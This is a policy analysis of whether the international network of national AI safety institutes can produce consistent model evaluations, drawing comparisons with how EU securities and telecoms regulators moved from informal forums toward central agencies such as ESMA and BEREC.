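# Can a network of national AI safety institutes produce consistent model evaluations?

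## The network of national AI institutes and three kinds of consistency

AI safety institutes are government-backed bodies that test advanced AI models and study the risks those models pose. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. Other governments followed, and since November 2024 ten members have cooperated in what is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science ("the Network"). Companies deploy the same models across borders, so tests of the same model in London and Singapore ought to give consistent results. The Network cannot compel its members to ensure that they do. European governments faced a similar problem when their national securities, telecoms and energy regulators had to apply common rules. In each field, an EU body eventually replaced an informal group of regulators or was placed above it.

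### What a model evaluation is

A model evaluation is a set of tasks and a scoring rule used to measure what an AI model can do or how it behaves. For example, to measure how well a model repairs security flaws in software, an evaluator might collect 50 short programs with one known flaw each, ask the model to repair them, and run an automatic check on each repaired program. If 31 pass, the model's score is 62%.

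That figure has a margin of error, because a different set of 50 programs would have produced a somewhat different score. If the programs are a random draw from a larger stock, the model's true success rate plausibly lies between about 49% and 75%. The score also depends on the evaluator's decisions, such as how to word the request, how many attempts to allow and which software tools to provide. Adjusting these settings so that the test shows what the model can do is called elicitation, and poor elicitation can make a capable model look weak.

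Governments set up institutes because they lacked people who could evaluate advanced AI models. According to Time, the British and American governments wanted the technical capacity to test the safety of the most advanced models themselves. Otherwise, they would have had to rely on the developers' own tests. The UK's AI Security Institute, a directorate of the country's science and technology ministry, has used this capacity to compare the hacking skills of open-weight models, which anyone can download, with those of models that companies keep on their own servers. Two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as the leading closed models of four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. A government that knows the size of this gap has some idea how long it has to prepare before a skill now behind a company's safeguards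 becomes available to everyone.

### From Seoul to San Diego and back

The Network began with a declaration that ten countries and the European Union adopted on 21 May 2024 at a summit in South Korea. The *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), published by the UK government, expresses a "shared ambition to develop an international network" and an intention to make the signatories' technical methods complementary and interoperable. The wording is cautious throughout. Governments may exchange or jointly create evaluations "where appropriate" and share information about models "as appropriate". The statement imposes no duties and sets up no organisation.

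The network launched six months later in San Francisco. NIST, the American standards agency that houses the US institute, described the launch in the notice *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch ...* (2024). The founding members were the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Kenya, France and the European Union, which joined as a separate member. Germany and Italy did not join, although they had signed in Seoul. Kenya had not signed but joined anyway. The United States became chair. The members chose four areas of work: safety research, good practice in testing, common approaches to matters such as interpreting test results, and inclusion and information sharing. By the launch, they had also completed a first joint test of a model.

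In December 2025 the members met again in San Diego, alongside a large AI research conference, and dropped the original name, International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The British press release, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025), presented the change as a sharper focus on the science of measurement and announced that the UK would be Network Coordinator. By then, the two oldest institutes no longer had "safety" in their names. The British one became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, as UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* noted. Later that year the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and by October 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

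The Network still had the same ten members when it met in Seoul in July 2026, according to the UK institute's account of the meeting, *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The account also announced the members' first joint guidance document. Germany may become the eleventh member. It decided in June 2026 to create its own institute, and *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) interprets Germany's joint statements with France and Britain as a sign that it intends to join.

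### What the Network lacks

The Network has no basis in treaty or statute. At the launch, its members left governance, structure and meeting frequency for later discussion. Their announcements since then mention a chair and then a coordinator, but no secretariat, common budget or voting rule. A member can ignore any recommendation it dislikes. Members also openly take part as national bodies with national aims. When the Network published a list of agreed testing practices in February 2026, NIST's notice, *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), stated that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network's discussions.

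Most of the institutes have little power at home either. Wählisch (2026) points out in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* that an institute may find a dangerous capability and still be unable to make the company strengthen its safeguards, delay a release or submit to more tests. The European Union is the exception because its AI Office, part of the European Commission, also enforces EU law on AI.

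Access to models depends largely on developers' goodwill. The American institute has signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*. Other developers have promised to give outside evaluators access. An agreement with one institute does not by itself give the other nine access. There is a case for keeping access voluntary. Pralle and colleagues report that German interest groups want the new institute kept well apart from regulators so that developers will trust it. But Wählisch points out that an institute that needs a company's permission to test has a reason to soften its conclusions about that company.

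The members are also very unequal. The American institute receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), published by ABC News. In *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (October 2026), the British finance ministry promised its country's institute an additional £120 million. The American institute has had no permanent head since its last director resigned after a few months, and the director before that lasted only days. Its staff now report informally to the White House, and Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reported a plan to transfer three senior officials there. A bill to give the institute a basis in law cleared a House committee in June 2026, as Roll Call reported in *Federal AI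 security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

According to the Associated Press, the American institute has stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular models perform. This is a problem for the Network because other institutes cannot check their scores against American ones unless the Americans share them privately. The American institute still writes guidance, and NIST is taking comments on one draft until February 2027.

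### Method, results and judgement

"Consistent evaluations" can mean three things, and a network might achieve one of them without the others.

Consistency of method means that evaluators follow the same procedure. Consistency of results means that evaluators testing the same model get scores that agree within their stated uncertainty. Consistency of judgement means that evaluators draw the same conclusion from the same results, for example that a model is too risky to release.

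Institutes can have consistency of method, at least in the method as written, without consistency of results. In an invented example, institutes A and B agree on a protocol for testing a new model. The model gets one attempt to repair each of 400 flawed programs, and both institutes use the same programs, instructions, tools and automatic check. Both follow the protocol exactly. At institute A the model repairs 240 programs, or 60%, and at institute B it repairs 192, or 48%. Each score has a margin of error of about five percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain the 12-point gap. After some weeks the two teams find the cause. Institute B reached the model through a cloud service that cut off very long answers, and the check counted every truncated answer as a failure. The protocol had no rule about truncated answers because nobody had thought of the problem.

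Institute B switches to another service, repeats the test and gets 59%, so the two institutes' scores now agree. Institute A advises its government that the model should be released only to vetted customers, because hospitals and water companies in its country run old software and a tool that finds flaws this well would help attackers first. Institute B sees no reason for delay, arguing that rival products already score 55% and that the people who maintain software need the help. Both institutes have read the figures correctly, but they disagree about how much risk is acceptable and who should bear it, and a more exact measurement would not resolve that disagreement.

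Two institutes with quite different procedures may also get the same score, by luck or because the differences happen not to matter. They may also get different scores and reach the same verdict, if both scores are well above the level that would worry either institute. Agreement on a verdict is therefore weak evidence that the measurements behind it were sound.

The three kinds of consistency require different work. Experts can improve consistency of method by meeting and writing guidance, as the Network has done. To establish consistency of results, several institutes have to test the same model, share their scores and trace the discrepancies, which takes staff, access and some willingness to look bad. Consistency of judgement requires a common view of how much risk is too much, or someone with the authority to decide. In 2024 the Network's plans partly addressed judgement, with common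 approaches to interpreting tests and a joint statement on how to assess risk. The focus it adopted in 2025, on measurement and the science behind it, is closer to method and results.

### Five steps from loose to central

Arrangements for getting national bodies to act alike differ mainly in what happens when one of them disagrees. For example, some institutes might want to give a model ten attempts at every task while others insist on one.

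The Network is an informal forum, so its members would discuss the number of attempts and perhaps publish a paper recommending ten. Members who prefer one attempt would carry on as before.

A legal act sets a formal committee's membership and tasks, and the committee often has a right to advise whoever makes the rules. It too can only make recommendations, but these have official standing, and members may have to explain publicly why they depart from them.

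A coordinating agency has its own legal personality, staff and budget, so it does not need to wait for members to lend it people. It can draft the protocol, organise the joint tests and publish which members used one attempt and which used ten. National bodies can still ignore it, though this would do some harm to their reputation.

If the national bodies fail to agree on the number, an agency that can make binding decisions can set it at ten. The national bodies still carry out the tests and deal with the companies.

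Under direct supervision, the central body also takes over testing the model and giving orders to the developer. The national bodies either assist or have no further role.

These steps describe powers, and a single organisation can have powers at several of them. An EU agency may supervise one type of firm directly, settle disputes between national regulators about another, and only advise on a third. A field doesn't have to go through the steps in order, or ever move beyond the first.

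In the European Union, moving a field from one step to another usually takes legislation. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes nearly all EU laws and can take a member state to court for failing to apply them. The Council, made up of ministers from the national governments, and the directly elected European Parliament then amend and adopt the proposals. For most laws about markets both must agree, and in the Council that normally means a large majority of governments. A proposal for a strong EU agency therefore needs the support of governments whose own regulators stand to lose powers to it. Those regulators do most of the daily work of applying EU law. They license, inspect and fine firms in their own countries, and the same European rule can be applied differently in Paris, Warsaw and Dublin.

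## Securities regulators: from an informal forum to direct EU supervision

Securities regulators oversee the markets in shares, bonds and investment funds. They license brokers and exchanges, check the documents that companies publish when they sell shares, and pursue insider dealing. Europe's securities regulators began to cooperate in an informal forum much like the Network. Now, less than thirty years later, an EU agency drafts many of the detailed rules they apply and supervises some firms itself. EU lawmakers are negotiating over which other firms it should supervise.

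### A club of regulators

In December 1997, 17 national regulators from the European Economic Area (the EU and neighbours such as Norway) signed a charter creating the Forum of European Securities Commissions (FESCO). No law obliged them to join, and the forum had no powers over them. In FESCO (2000), a report on the forum's work, the chairman called the forum a "club" of national regulators. The heads of the member regulators met about four times a year and decided by consensus. The secretariat consisted of a secretary general and four officers, all from member regulators. Expert groups drafted the forum's papers and dissolved when they had finished.

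Most of these papers set standards that filled gaps in EU directives, which each country has to turn into national law. One standard listed the conditions an exchange had to meet before members would treat it as a "regulated market", a status that let it do business across the whole area. The standards were not legally binding, and each regulator applied them as far as its own powers allowed. In September 2000 FESCO published a paper showing how far each member had implemented two of the standards. This put some pressure on the slow members but had no other consequences.

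The forum also could not change the law. A company that wanted to raise money in several countries had to deal with several regulators, each with its own requirements for the prospectus, the document that describes the company to investors. In a paper on this problem, FESCO members agreed that one regulator's approval should be enough and that the others should simply receive a notification. But they noted that the EU might have to amend its directives first.

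### Four levels and a new committee

In July 2000 the EU's finance ministers asked seven experts, led by the central banker Alexandre Lamfalussy, how to improve the regulation of securities markets. The Committee of Wise Men (2001), as the group called itself, found that EU lawmaking was too slow and rigid for financial markets, and that countries implemented the same rules differently, so the same type of business received different treatment. The committee considered a single European regulator impractical at the time and recommended a four-level procedure instead.

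The later law on prospectuses shows how the levels fit together. At Level 1, the Parliament and the Council adopted a directive in 2003 that set out the principles, including the one FESCO had wanted, that a prospectus approved in one country is valid in all of them. At Level 2, the Commission added the details in 2004, such as which financial information a prospectus must contain, after consulting the national regulators and then getting approval from a committee of government representatives. At Level 3, the regulators agreed on recommendations for applying these details in the same way. At Level 4, the Commission enforces the rules.

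The regulators did their part of this work in the Committee of European Securities Regulators (CESR), which the Commission established on 6 June 2001. FESCO's members agreed the committee's draft charter themselves, according to Financial Regulation International's *Agreement on the Charter of the Committee of European Securities Regulators*. In the five steps described earlier, this was the move from informal forum to formal committee. CESR had an official right to advise on EU rules, but it still had a small secretariat, relied on its members' staff and took non-binding decisions.

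In *The Shared Executive in the European Union*, a working paper based on more than 400 CESR documents, Yesilkagit (2010) found that the committee had considerable freedom in practice. Advice at Level 2 began with a request from the Commission and took about a year. At Level 3, CESR could start work on guidelines without a request, and it often set up short-lived groups to deal with sudden events. Yesilkagit concluded that CESR operated like an autonomous agency at this level, although it could not bind anyone.

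CESR tried several ways of getting members to follow its voluntary standards. From 2003 a review panel compared how members applied them. Regulators first assessed themselves, colleagues from other countries checked the answers, and CESR published the results. CESR also moved away from consensus. At first, members used qualified majority voting, which gave larger countries more votes, only for advice to the Commission. In 2008 they extended it to Level 3, so one regulator could no longer block a guideline. A regulator that lost the vote could still ignore the guideline, but had to explain why.

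None of this gave the committee a way to deal with a regulator that was content to differ from the others. In a draft report, the Financial Services Committee (FSC), a group of senior national officials, admitted that convergence was "not an easy task" and asked the EU institutions for renewed political support. Its practical proposals included joint inspection teams, staff exchanges and common training. These might help regulators understand one another's methods, but all of them depended on regulators wanting to cooperate.

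### One rule and two readings

The rules for investment funds show how regulators can apply the same text differently. EU law allows a fund sold to the general public to put up to 10% of its money into securities outside a list of approved assets.

Suppose such a fund spends €15 million on units in hedge funds, which often take larger risks and can be hard to sell quickly. Some national regulators let funds use the 10% allowance for these units, so the fund would be €5 million below the limit. On a stricter reading, the allowance covered only instruments such as shares and bonds, so the fund could not hold these units at all and would be €15 million over the limit. Because a fund licensed in one EU country can sell to investors in all the others, a manager could choose a lenient regulator and still find customers in a strict country.

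The regulators all had the same rule, but it did not clearly cover the doubtful case, as with the two AI institutes and the truncated answers. Regulators still read the rule differently after CESR was replaced. Its successor issued an opinion in favour of the strict reading in November 2012, and funds had until the end of 2013 to comply.

### The financial crisis and a European authority

After the American bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, many European regulators restricted short selling. A short seller borrows shares, sells them and hopes to buy them back more cheaply before returning them. Regulators feared that short selling would drive down the share prices of weakened banks. The restrictions covered different shares and trades in different countries. The Committee of European Securities Regulators (CESR) could compile a list of the national measures, but it could not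 make regulators align them.

The Commission asked a group led by Jacques de Larosière, a former head of the International Monetary Fund, how to reform financial supervision. In February 2009, the group recommended turning CESR and the corresponding committees for banking and insurance into European authorities that could settle disputes between national regulators and set binding standards. The group wanted national regulators to keep supervising most firms day to day, but proposed that the securities authority supervise credit rating agencies directly.

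The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) opened in Paris in January 2011. Some scholars argue that the EU institutions created it partly to regain control of CESR. Unlike CESR, ESMA is an EU agency, and it drafts technical standards that become binding law once the Commission adopts them. Its guidelines are still voluntary, but national regulators must make every effort to follow them and must tell ESMA why if they will not.

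ESMA can also act against a national regulator in some circumstances. It can impose a solution if two regulators cannot settle certain disputes, and it can order national regulators to take particular measures if the Council declares an emergency. If a regulator breaks EU law, ESMA can investigate and recommend a remedy, and the Commission can follow with a formal opinion. If the regulator still refuses to comply, ESMA may give orders directly to the firm involved.

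However, national regulators control the use of these powers. Their heads sit on ESMA's main decision-making body, the Board of Supervisors. According to Finantsinspektsioon, the Estonian regulator, ESMA's chair and the Commission's representative are members without a vote. A decision against one regulator therefore needs the votes of the others, who may later face such a decision themselves.

Credit rating agencies are different because ESMA supervises them itself. These companies grade how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. Before the crisis they gave top grades to many mortgage investments that later lost much of their value. Since July 2011 ESMA has registered, inspected and, where necessary, fined the agencies established in the EU. In 2019, for example, it fined Fitch about €5.1 million for breaking rules on conflicts of interest. A few groups dominate this business and investors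 everywhere use the same ratings, so there was a good case for a single supervisor. Having one means national regulators can no longer apply the rules differently. But ESMA can still make mistakes, and there is no second supervisor whose findings might reveal them.

### How much power an agency may have

The Meroni doctrine limits the powers that EU lawmakers can give an agency. It comes from a judgment of 13 June 1958, in a case where Meroni, an Italian steel company, challenged a charge under a scrap metal scheme. The High Authority, a forerunner of the Commission, had left much of the scheme's management to two bodies under private law. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that the High Authority could delegate clearly defined executive powers if a court could check their use against objective criteria. The High Authority could not delegate wide discretion, because the bodies would then be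 making economic policy in place of the institution that the treaty had made responsible for it.

More than fifty years later, the United Kingdom used this doctrine against ESMA. A 2012 law allowed the agency to restrict or ban short selling across the EU if it threatened the orderly functioning of markets or the stability of the financial system. The British government argued that ESMA would have to decide whether a threat existed, which measure to take and whether the benefits outweighed the harm. It said that these were difficult judgements with large economic consequences, and that the Meroni judgment had ruled out this kind of discretion.

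The Court rejected the challenge on 22 January 2014, in case C-270/12. Under the law, ESMA could act only if the threat had effects across borders and national regulators had done nothing or too little. It had to weigh specified factors, consult the EU body that monitors risks to the financial system, and review its measures at least every three months. The Court found these limits precise enough for judges to review ESMA's decisions. It also noted that ESMA, unlike the bodies in the 1958 case, was a public body that EU lawmakers had created.

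The Court's adviser in the case, Advocate General Niilo Jääskinen, had recommended striking down the power on another ground. He argued that the treaty article on harmonising national laws did not allow the EU to let an agency replace a national regulator's decision with its own. The Court rejected this argument too.

The judgment left the Meroni doctrine in place but showed that an agency can have considerable powers within it. The British objection was reasonable, since a phrase like "orderly functioning" still leaves a good deal of discretion. But the Court was satisfied because the law defined when ESMA could act and what it had to consider. Lawmakers can write a threshold into law for an agency to apply, but it would be harder to let the agency decide for itself how much risk the public should accept.

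ESMA first used the power in March 2020, when the pandemic shook stock markets. It lowered the threshold at which investors throughout the EU had to report short positions to national regulators from 0.2% to 0.1% of a company's share capital. In the same week, regulators in Austria, Belgium, France, Greece, Italy and Spain banned new short positions in shares, while Germany and most other countries did not. Uniform reporting gave regulators better and more comparable information, but they still reached different conclusions about what the situation required.

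### Did supervision become more uniform?

The evidence on everyday supervision is mixed at best. The European Court of Auditors, which examines how EU bodies perform, reviewed investment funds in a 2022 special report, *Investment funds: EU actions have not yet created a true single market benefiting investors*. It found that ESMA's efforts to make national supervision more consistent had limited success, partly because ESMA depended on the goodwill of national regulators, who also dominate its board. Board members had a reason to go easy on a regulator that disliked a recommendation, since they might soon want the same leniency.

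ESMA's own reviews have also found problems. In July 2025 it published a review of how Malta's regulator had licensed a crypto company. The reviewers were satisfied with the regulator's staff and expertise, but found that it had granted the licence before resolving some important questions about the company and should have examined the application more thoroughly. One case cannot show how common such lapses are, but they worry other countries because a crypto licence from Malta is valid throughout the EU. In September 2025 the French, Italian and Austrian regulators called for ESMA to supervise the largest crypto companies directly. It seems that national regulators do not always resist giving up powers, especially when they distrust another country's supervision.

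An earlier attempt to expand ESMA's role had achieved little. In 2017 the Commission proposed that ESMA supervise certain funds and prospectuses and that an independent board take many of its decisions. Governments and the Parliament removed most of this before adopting the reform in 2019. ESMA did gain direct supervision of some important financial benchmarks and of companies that report trading data. The governments' compromise also let ESMA and its sister authorities temporarily prohibit or restrict the sale of harmful financial products, according to Agence Europe's *Agreement in principle in Council on reform*.

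### The package of December 2025

On 4 December 2025 the Commission tried again with its Market Integration and Supervision Package. It proposed that ESMA supervise every crypto company in the EU, along with three kinds of institution once they are large or important enough to count as "significant":

- trading venues, such as stock exchanges;
- central counterparties, which stand between buyers and sellers so that neither suffers if the other fails to pay;
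- central securities depositories, which hold and transfer shares and bonds.

Companies that run markets in more than one country could also choose ESMA supervision. National regulators would remain responsible for detecting market abuse and overseeing companies that issue shares.

The Commission also wanted to change who makes ESMA's decisions. The Council of the EU's *Presidency Steering Note on the Market Integration and Supervision Package* (2026) explains that a new Executive Board with five independent members would make decisions about individual firms. The Board of Supervisors could object to its main decisions, but only by a reinforced qualified majority. The Executive Board would also run peer reviews and settle disputes. In some cross-border cases where a national regulator had failed to act, the Executive Board could instruct either that regulator or the firm itself. These changes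 would address the weakness the auditors had described, because national regulators would no longer have to vote against one of their own.

Finance ministers first discussed the package on 12 December 2025, and Agence Europe's *Contrasting reactions from EU countries to plan for enhanced market supervision* recorded several objections. Gilles Roth of Luxembourg, a major centre for investment funds, said centralised supervision would add complexity and costs without unlocking the capital Europe needs. Italy's Giancarlo Giorgetti thought direct supervision "a bit premature" because ESMA had little experience of it and lacked the capacity. Sweden's Niklas Wykman asked how national and EU authorities would work together in a crisis.

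The Swedish question matters because a national government might have to pay to rescue or wind down a central counterparty that failed. Under the proposal, ESMA would supervise the institution while the financial risk stayed with the country. That gives a government good reason to want its own regulator involved, however good ESMA's supervision is. Several governments therefore asked for joint supervisory teams, in which national staff would work alongside ESMA's.

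The Meroni doctrine came up again when national officials asked the Council's lawyers whether some of the proposed provisions on funds and on ESMA's powers were compatible with it, according to the Council of the EU's *Progress Report on the Market Integration and Supervision Package* (2026). The Commission also proposed that fees from supervised firms cover about 65% of ESMA's budget in the long run, up from about 35%, and that the EU and national regulators split the cost of ESMA's new coordinating work equally. Most governments wanted changes to these arrangements and tighter control of the agency's spending.

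Other governments wanted a strong agency. At a ministers' meeting in July 2026, Agence Europe reported, the Dutch minister called for ESMA to supervise a substantial number of large firms under a "decisive and independent" board. The French minister wanted direct supervision to extend to every part of the market. The disagreement had narrowed by then, as most governments accepted in principle that the most important cross-border firms should be supervised centrally. A broad majority had also asked in May for ESMA to take on only significant crypto companies, according to a later note from the Council of the EU.

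On 9 October 2026 the finance ministers agreed the main elements of the Council's position. They kept the Executive Board, which would have a chair and five independent members, according to The Brussels Times' *EU targets financial overhaul to unify markets and reshape savings into investment* (2026). The Board of Supervisors would remain ESMA's main body for rules, strategy and the budget. The ministers also asked for more precise criteria for which market operators come under ESMA, and for the criteria for trading venues to be reviewed after two years.

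Their reactions suggest that each could present the compromise as a success. Ireland's finance minister, Simon Harris, called the deal the "biggest move in decades", The Irish Times' *EU governments agree on long-stalled capital markets reform* (2026) reported. Roth called it a "win-win compromise", according to Chronicle.lu's *Luxembourg Welcomes Agreement on European Financial Market Integration at Ecofin* (2026). Tageblatt's *Wir wurden gehört* (2026) described relief in Luxembourg's fund industry that the centralisation Paris and Brussels had wanted had been dropped. In a statement distributed as APA-OTS's *Marterbauer* (2026), Austria's finance minister said the country supported the deal although it had not got everything it asked for.

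The European Parliament's economic committee went further on 7 December 2026, voting 38 to 8 for a version of the main regulation that would have ESMA supervise all central counterparties and central securities depositories, however small. The Brussels Times' *MEPs back tighter EU-wide market rules, eyeing securities supervision changes* (2026) reported that national regulators would keep some monitoring duties while ESMA builds capacity. In a separate 38 to 8 vote, the committee backed an ESMA-led group of national supervisors for large fund managers. In Luxembourg, Paperjam's *Le Parlement européen veut élargir les pouvoirs de l'Esma* noted that the committee's position went beyond the compromise Roth had defended.

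| Type of firm | Commission proposal, December 2025 | Council position, October 2026 | Parliament committee, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central counterparties | Significant ones | Major ones | All |
| Central securities depositories | Significant ones | Major ones | All |
| Trading venues | Significant ones | The most significant cross-border ones | Significant ones |
| Crypto companies | All | At first, only the most significant cross-border ones | Significant ones |

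The committee's negotiating mandate was due to go before the full Parliament at its December session. The Parliament and the Council must then agree on a common text before ESMA gains any of these powers. EU leaders asked for agreement by the end of 2026, which leaves the negotiators a few weeks at most.

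## Telecoms regulators: a central authority proposed and refused

National telecoms regulators decide when a phone or internet company is so powerful that it must open its network to rivals, and on what terms. In most European countries, that company was at first the former state monopoly, which owned nearly all the lines into people's homes. The Commission proposed a central authority for telecoms in 2007, more than a year before the de Larosière group recommended one for securities. Governments refused it, and in 2018 they refused a weaker version. They have been discussing a third plan since January 2026.

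### Two groups and a refused authority

Telecoms regulators founded the Independent Regulators Group (IRG) in 1997, the same year that securities regulators founded FESCO. Like FESCO, the IRG was an informal club, and its common principles were not binding.

In 2002 a new set of EU telecoms laws required each regulator to analyse its own markets and choose its own measures. To keep those choices reasonably consistent, the Commission set up the European Regulators Group (ERG) in July of that year. The ERG had much the same members as the IRG, but it officially advised the Commission, which attended its meetings and provided its secretariat. The IRG continued as a place for regulators to talk among themselves.

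The ERG worked mostly by consensus, and members could ignore its common positions. The Commission complained that the results were vague enough to suit everyone and that companies operating in several countries still faced different obligations in each. In November 2007 it proposed to replace the group with a European Electronic Communications Market Authority, an EU agency with its own staff that would also absorb the EU's network security agency. The heads of the national regulators would have formed one of the authority's boards, but the Commission and the Council would have appointed its administrative board. The Commission could already veto a regulator's finding that a company was too powerful, and it now also asked for a veto over the obligations that the regulator then imposed.

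The national regulators objected that the authority would depend too much on the Commission and know too little about local markets. Most governments agreed, and saw no reason to pay for another agency. The Parliament also rejected the plan, but wanted the regulators' group to have a firm basis in EU law. The Council preferred a looser arrangement.

The compromise of November 2009 created the Body of European Regulators for Electronic Communications (BEREC). The heads of the national regulators make its decisions, supported by a small office in Riga that is an EU agency. BEREC itself is not an agency, has no legal personality and cannot bind anyone, so it is still a formal committee in the five steps described earlier. In *How regulatory networks shaped institutional reform under the EU telecoms framework*, Boeger and Corkin (2012) describe the result as the old networked model "albeit with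 some hardening", and argue that the regulators' own network helped shape it.

### How a national decision gets checked

Suppose a regulator wants the largest broadband company in its country to rent lines to rivals at a regulated price. The regulator first defines the market, for example wholesale access to fixed lines throughout the country. Then it examines whether the company has "significant market power", which roughly means that the company can set prices without worrying much about competitors or customers. If the company has such power, the regulator chooses obligations, known as remedies, to deal with the problem. Before adopting these measures, the regulator must send a draft to the Commission, BEREC and the other national regulators, who have a month to comment.

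If the Commission has serious doubts about the market definition or the finding of market power, it can delay the draft for another two months while BEREC gives an opinion, and can then veto it. The Commission has used this power sparingly. In October 2004, before BEREC existed, it stopped the Finnish regulator from declaring that TeliaSonera had significant power in a wholesale mobile market, because it found the evidence insufficient.

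If the Commission doubts the remedy, it can hold up the draft for three months, and BEREC again gives an opinion. After that, the Commission can normally only recommend that the regulator amend or withdraw the draft (BEREC, 2026). A regulator that goes ahead anyway has to give its reasons.

CESR's review panel compared what securities regulators had already done, whereas the telecoms procedure brings disagreements into the open before a decision takes effect, when it is still fairly easy to change. The procedure also requires a regulator to explain its reasoning to readers who know the subject. However, it delays decisions, and on remedies it cannot force a determined regulator to give way.

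### One kind of call, several prices

Call termination charges show what the procedure could and could not do. When a customer of one mobile network calls a customer of another, the caller's network pays the other network a per-minute charge. There is no other way to reach that number, so every network has a monopoly over calls to its own customers. Regulators throughout the EU agreed on this, and all could require charges based on cost. Yet around 2008 the charge was about 2 cents a minute in Cyprus and more than 15 cents in Bulgaria.

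Network costs differ from country to country, and some regulators had started cutting charges earlier than others. But regulators also disagreed about which costs to count. In May 2009 the Commission recommended counting only the costs that a network would save if it stopped accepting calls from other networks, and asked regulators to apply this method by the end of 2012.

The choice of method makes a large difference. If a network receives 2 billion minutes of calls a year from other networks and would save €20 million by refusing them, the charge under the Commission's method is 1 cent a minute. Another regulator might add €16 million as a share of the cost of masts and head office, which the network would have to pay anyway, and arrive at 1.8 cents. Both charges are "based on cost" and calculated correctly.

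Actual charges differed by about as much. In 2013 Germany's regulator proposed 1.85 cents, falling to 1.79, while regulators that used the recommended method were getting about 1 cent. BEREC shared the Commission's doubts about the German draft, and the Commission recommended that the regulator amend or withdraw it. The regulator adopted the charges anyway. The Dutch regulator wanted to use the recommended method, which gave about 1 cent, but a national court blocked it and the charge was nearly 1.9 cents. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that national courts could depart from the recommendation only for reasons related to the facts of the particular case. Germany's regulator switched to the recommended method the same year.

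The common method had brought charges much closer together, but this had taken seven years and a court judgment. The EU's 2018 telecoms law then moved the decision from national regulators to the Commission, which had to set one maximum charge for the whole EU. The cap for mobile calls has been 0.2 cents a minute since January 2024.

In the terms used for AI evaluations, most of the later gap between Germany and its neighbours was a difference of method, which guidance could close wherever regulators were willing to follow it. The cap gave every country the same price whether or not their regulators agreed about costs. That works for prices because someone has the authority to fix them, but setting a maximum score would not make two laboratories' measurements of an AI model agree.

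### A second refusal, and a mixed evaluation

The Commission tried again in 2016, proposing to turn BEREC itself into an EU agency. When the Parliament and the Council adopted the reform in December 2018, they kept BEREC separate from its office. They gave BEREC more work, including guidelines on how to apply the new law and EU-wide databases on matters such as phone numbers. They also allowed the Commission to veto a few kinds of remedy, but only if BEREC agreed with the Commission's doubts.

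In January 2026 the European Commission's *Evaluation of BEREC and the BEREC Office* concluded that both bodies had been "quite effective". National regulators valued BEREC's 11 sets of guidelines, and the arrangement had helped bring their approaches closer. But it also found that the guidelines had not been enough to create a single telecoms market, because they were not binding and always left national regulators room to differ.

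The evaluation identified several weaknesses in how BEREC works:

- It can adopt opinions by simple majority but usually looks for consensus, which in the Commission's view favours cautious national positions over European ones.
- Larger regulators often lead the working groups, so a paper may not represent the whole membership.
- Some members are responsible for radio spectrum, cybersecurity or digital services at home and others are not, which leaves gaps in what BEREC as a whole knows.
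- The office mostly does administrative work and has trouble keeping staff. The Commission and many national regulators would like it to do more data collection and analysis.

These criticisms are plausible, but they don't establish that a central agency would have done better. The Commission acknowledges that many things unrelated to BEREC also kept the telecoms market divided. It is also hardly neutral, since it had already asked for a stronger European body twice and published the evaluation on the same day as its third proposal.

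### The Digital Networks Act

On 21 January 2026 the Commission proposed the Digital Networks Act, a single regulation that would replace the 2018 telecoms law and the separate law on BEREC. Unlike a directive, a regulation applies directly in every member state. According to *Digital Networks Act*, the European Parliament's summary of the proposal, the EU still has 27 national telecoms markets, and the barriers between them make it harder for operators to grow and invest. The Commission also argues that satellite services and networks that run partly in the cloud have made the focus on national markets less suitable.

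Bertuzzi and Newman reported in *Upcoming EU telecom law overhaul fails internal review* (2025) that the Commission's internal review body had rejected the first version of the proposal's impact assessment. Regulatory governance was one of the body's concerns.

The Act would keep BEREC but replace its support office with an Office for Digital Networks. The new Office would also serve a second body, for radio spectrum, and do some substantive work of its own. BEREC (2026) described the proposed changes and its own preferences in a paper on governance.

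| Matter | Commission proposal | BEREC's preference |
|---|---|---|
| Working groups | Office staff may chair them | National experts chair them, as now |
| Decisions that now need a two-thirds majority | Simple majority of all members | Two thirds |
| EU plan for crises affecting digital networks | The Office prepares it | BEREC prepares it with the Office's help |
| Report on progress towards a single market | The Office drafts it | BEREC adopts it with the Office's help |
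| The Office's staff and finances | The Commission can veto board decisions | No such veto |

The working groups write the drafts on which the heads of the regulators later vote, and whoever chairs a group has much influence over its draft. The Commission thinks that help from the Office would make BEREC's work more European in outlook and less dependent on a few large regulators. BEREC replies that the national regulators have the expertise and that the present voting rules have not prevented ambitious guidelines. It fears gradually becoming a centralised agency.

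BEREC worries that other national authorities, as well as the Commission, could weaken regulators' independence. EU law requires telecoms regulators to be independent of governments and of the companies they regulate. The Act would let other national authorities, which need not be independent, take part in the working groups. A ministry official could then help draft guidance for the regulators. BEREC suggests consulting such authorities on projects that concern them, but not including them in the groups. It also fears that funding the Office from charges on spectrum and phone numbers could leave some national regulators short of money.

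BEREC supports parts of the plan. It wants the law to give all national regulators more similar tasks, which would address one of the weaknesses the Commission found, and it accepts a stronger support role for the Office. Marko Mišmaš, who chairs BEREC and heads the Slovenian regulator AKOS, told a Parliament committee that the reform should be evolution, not revolution.

### The veto returns

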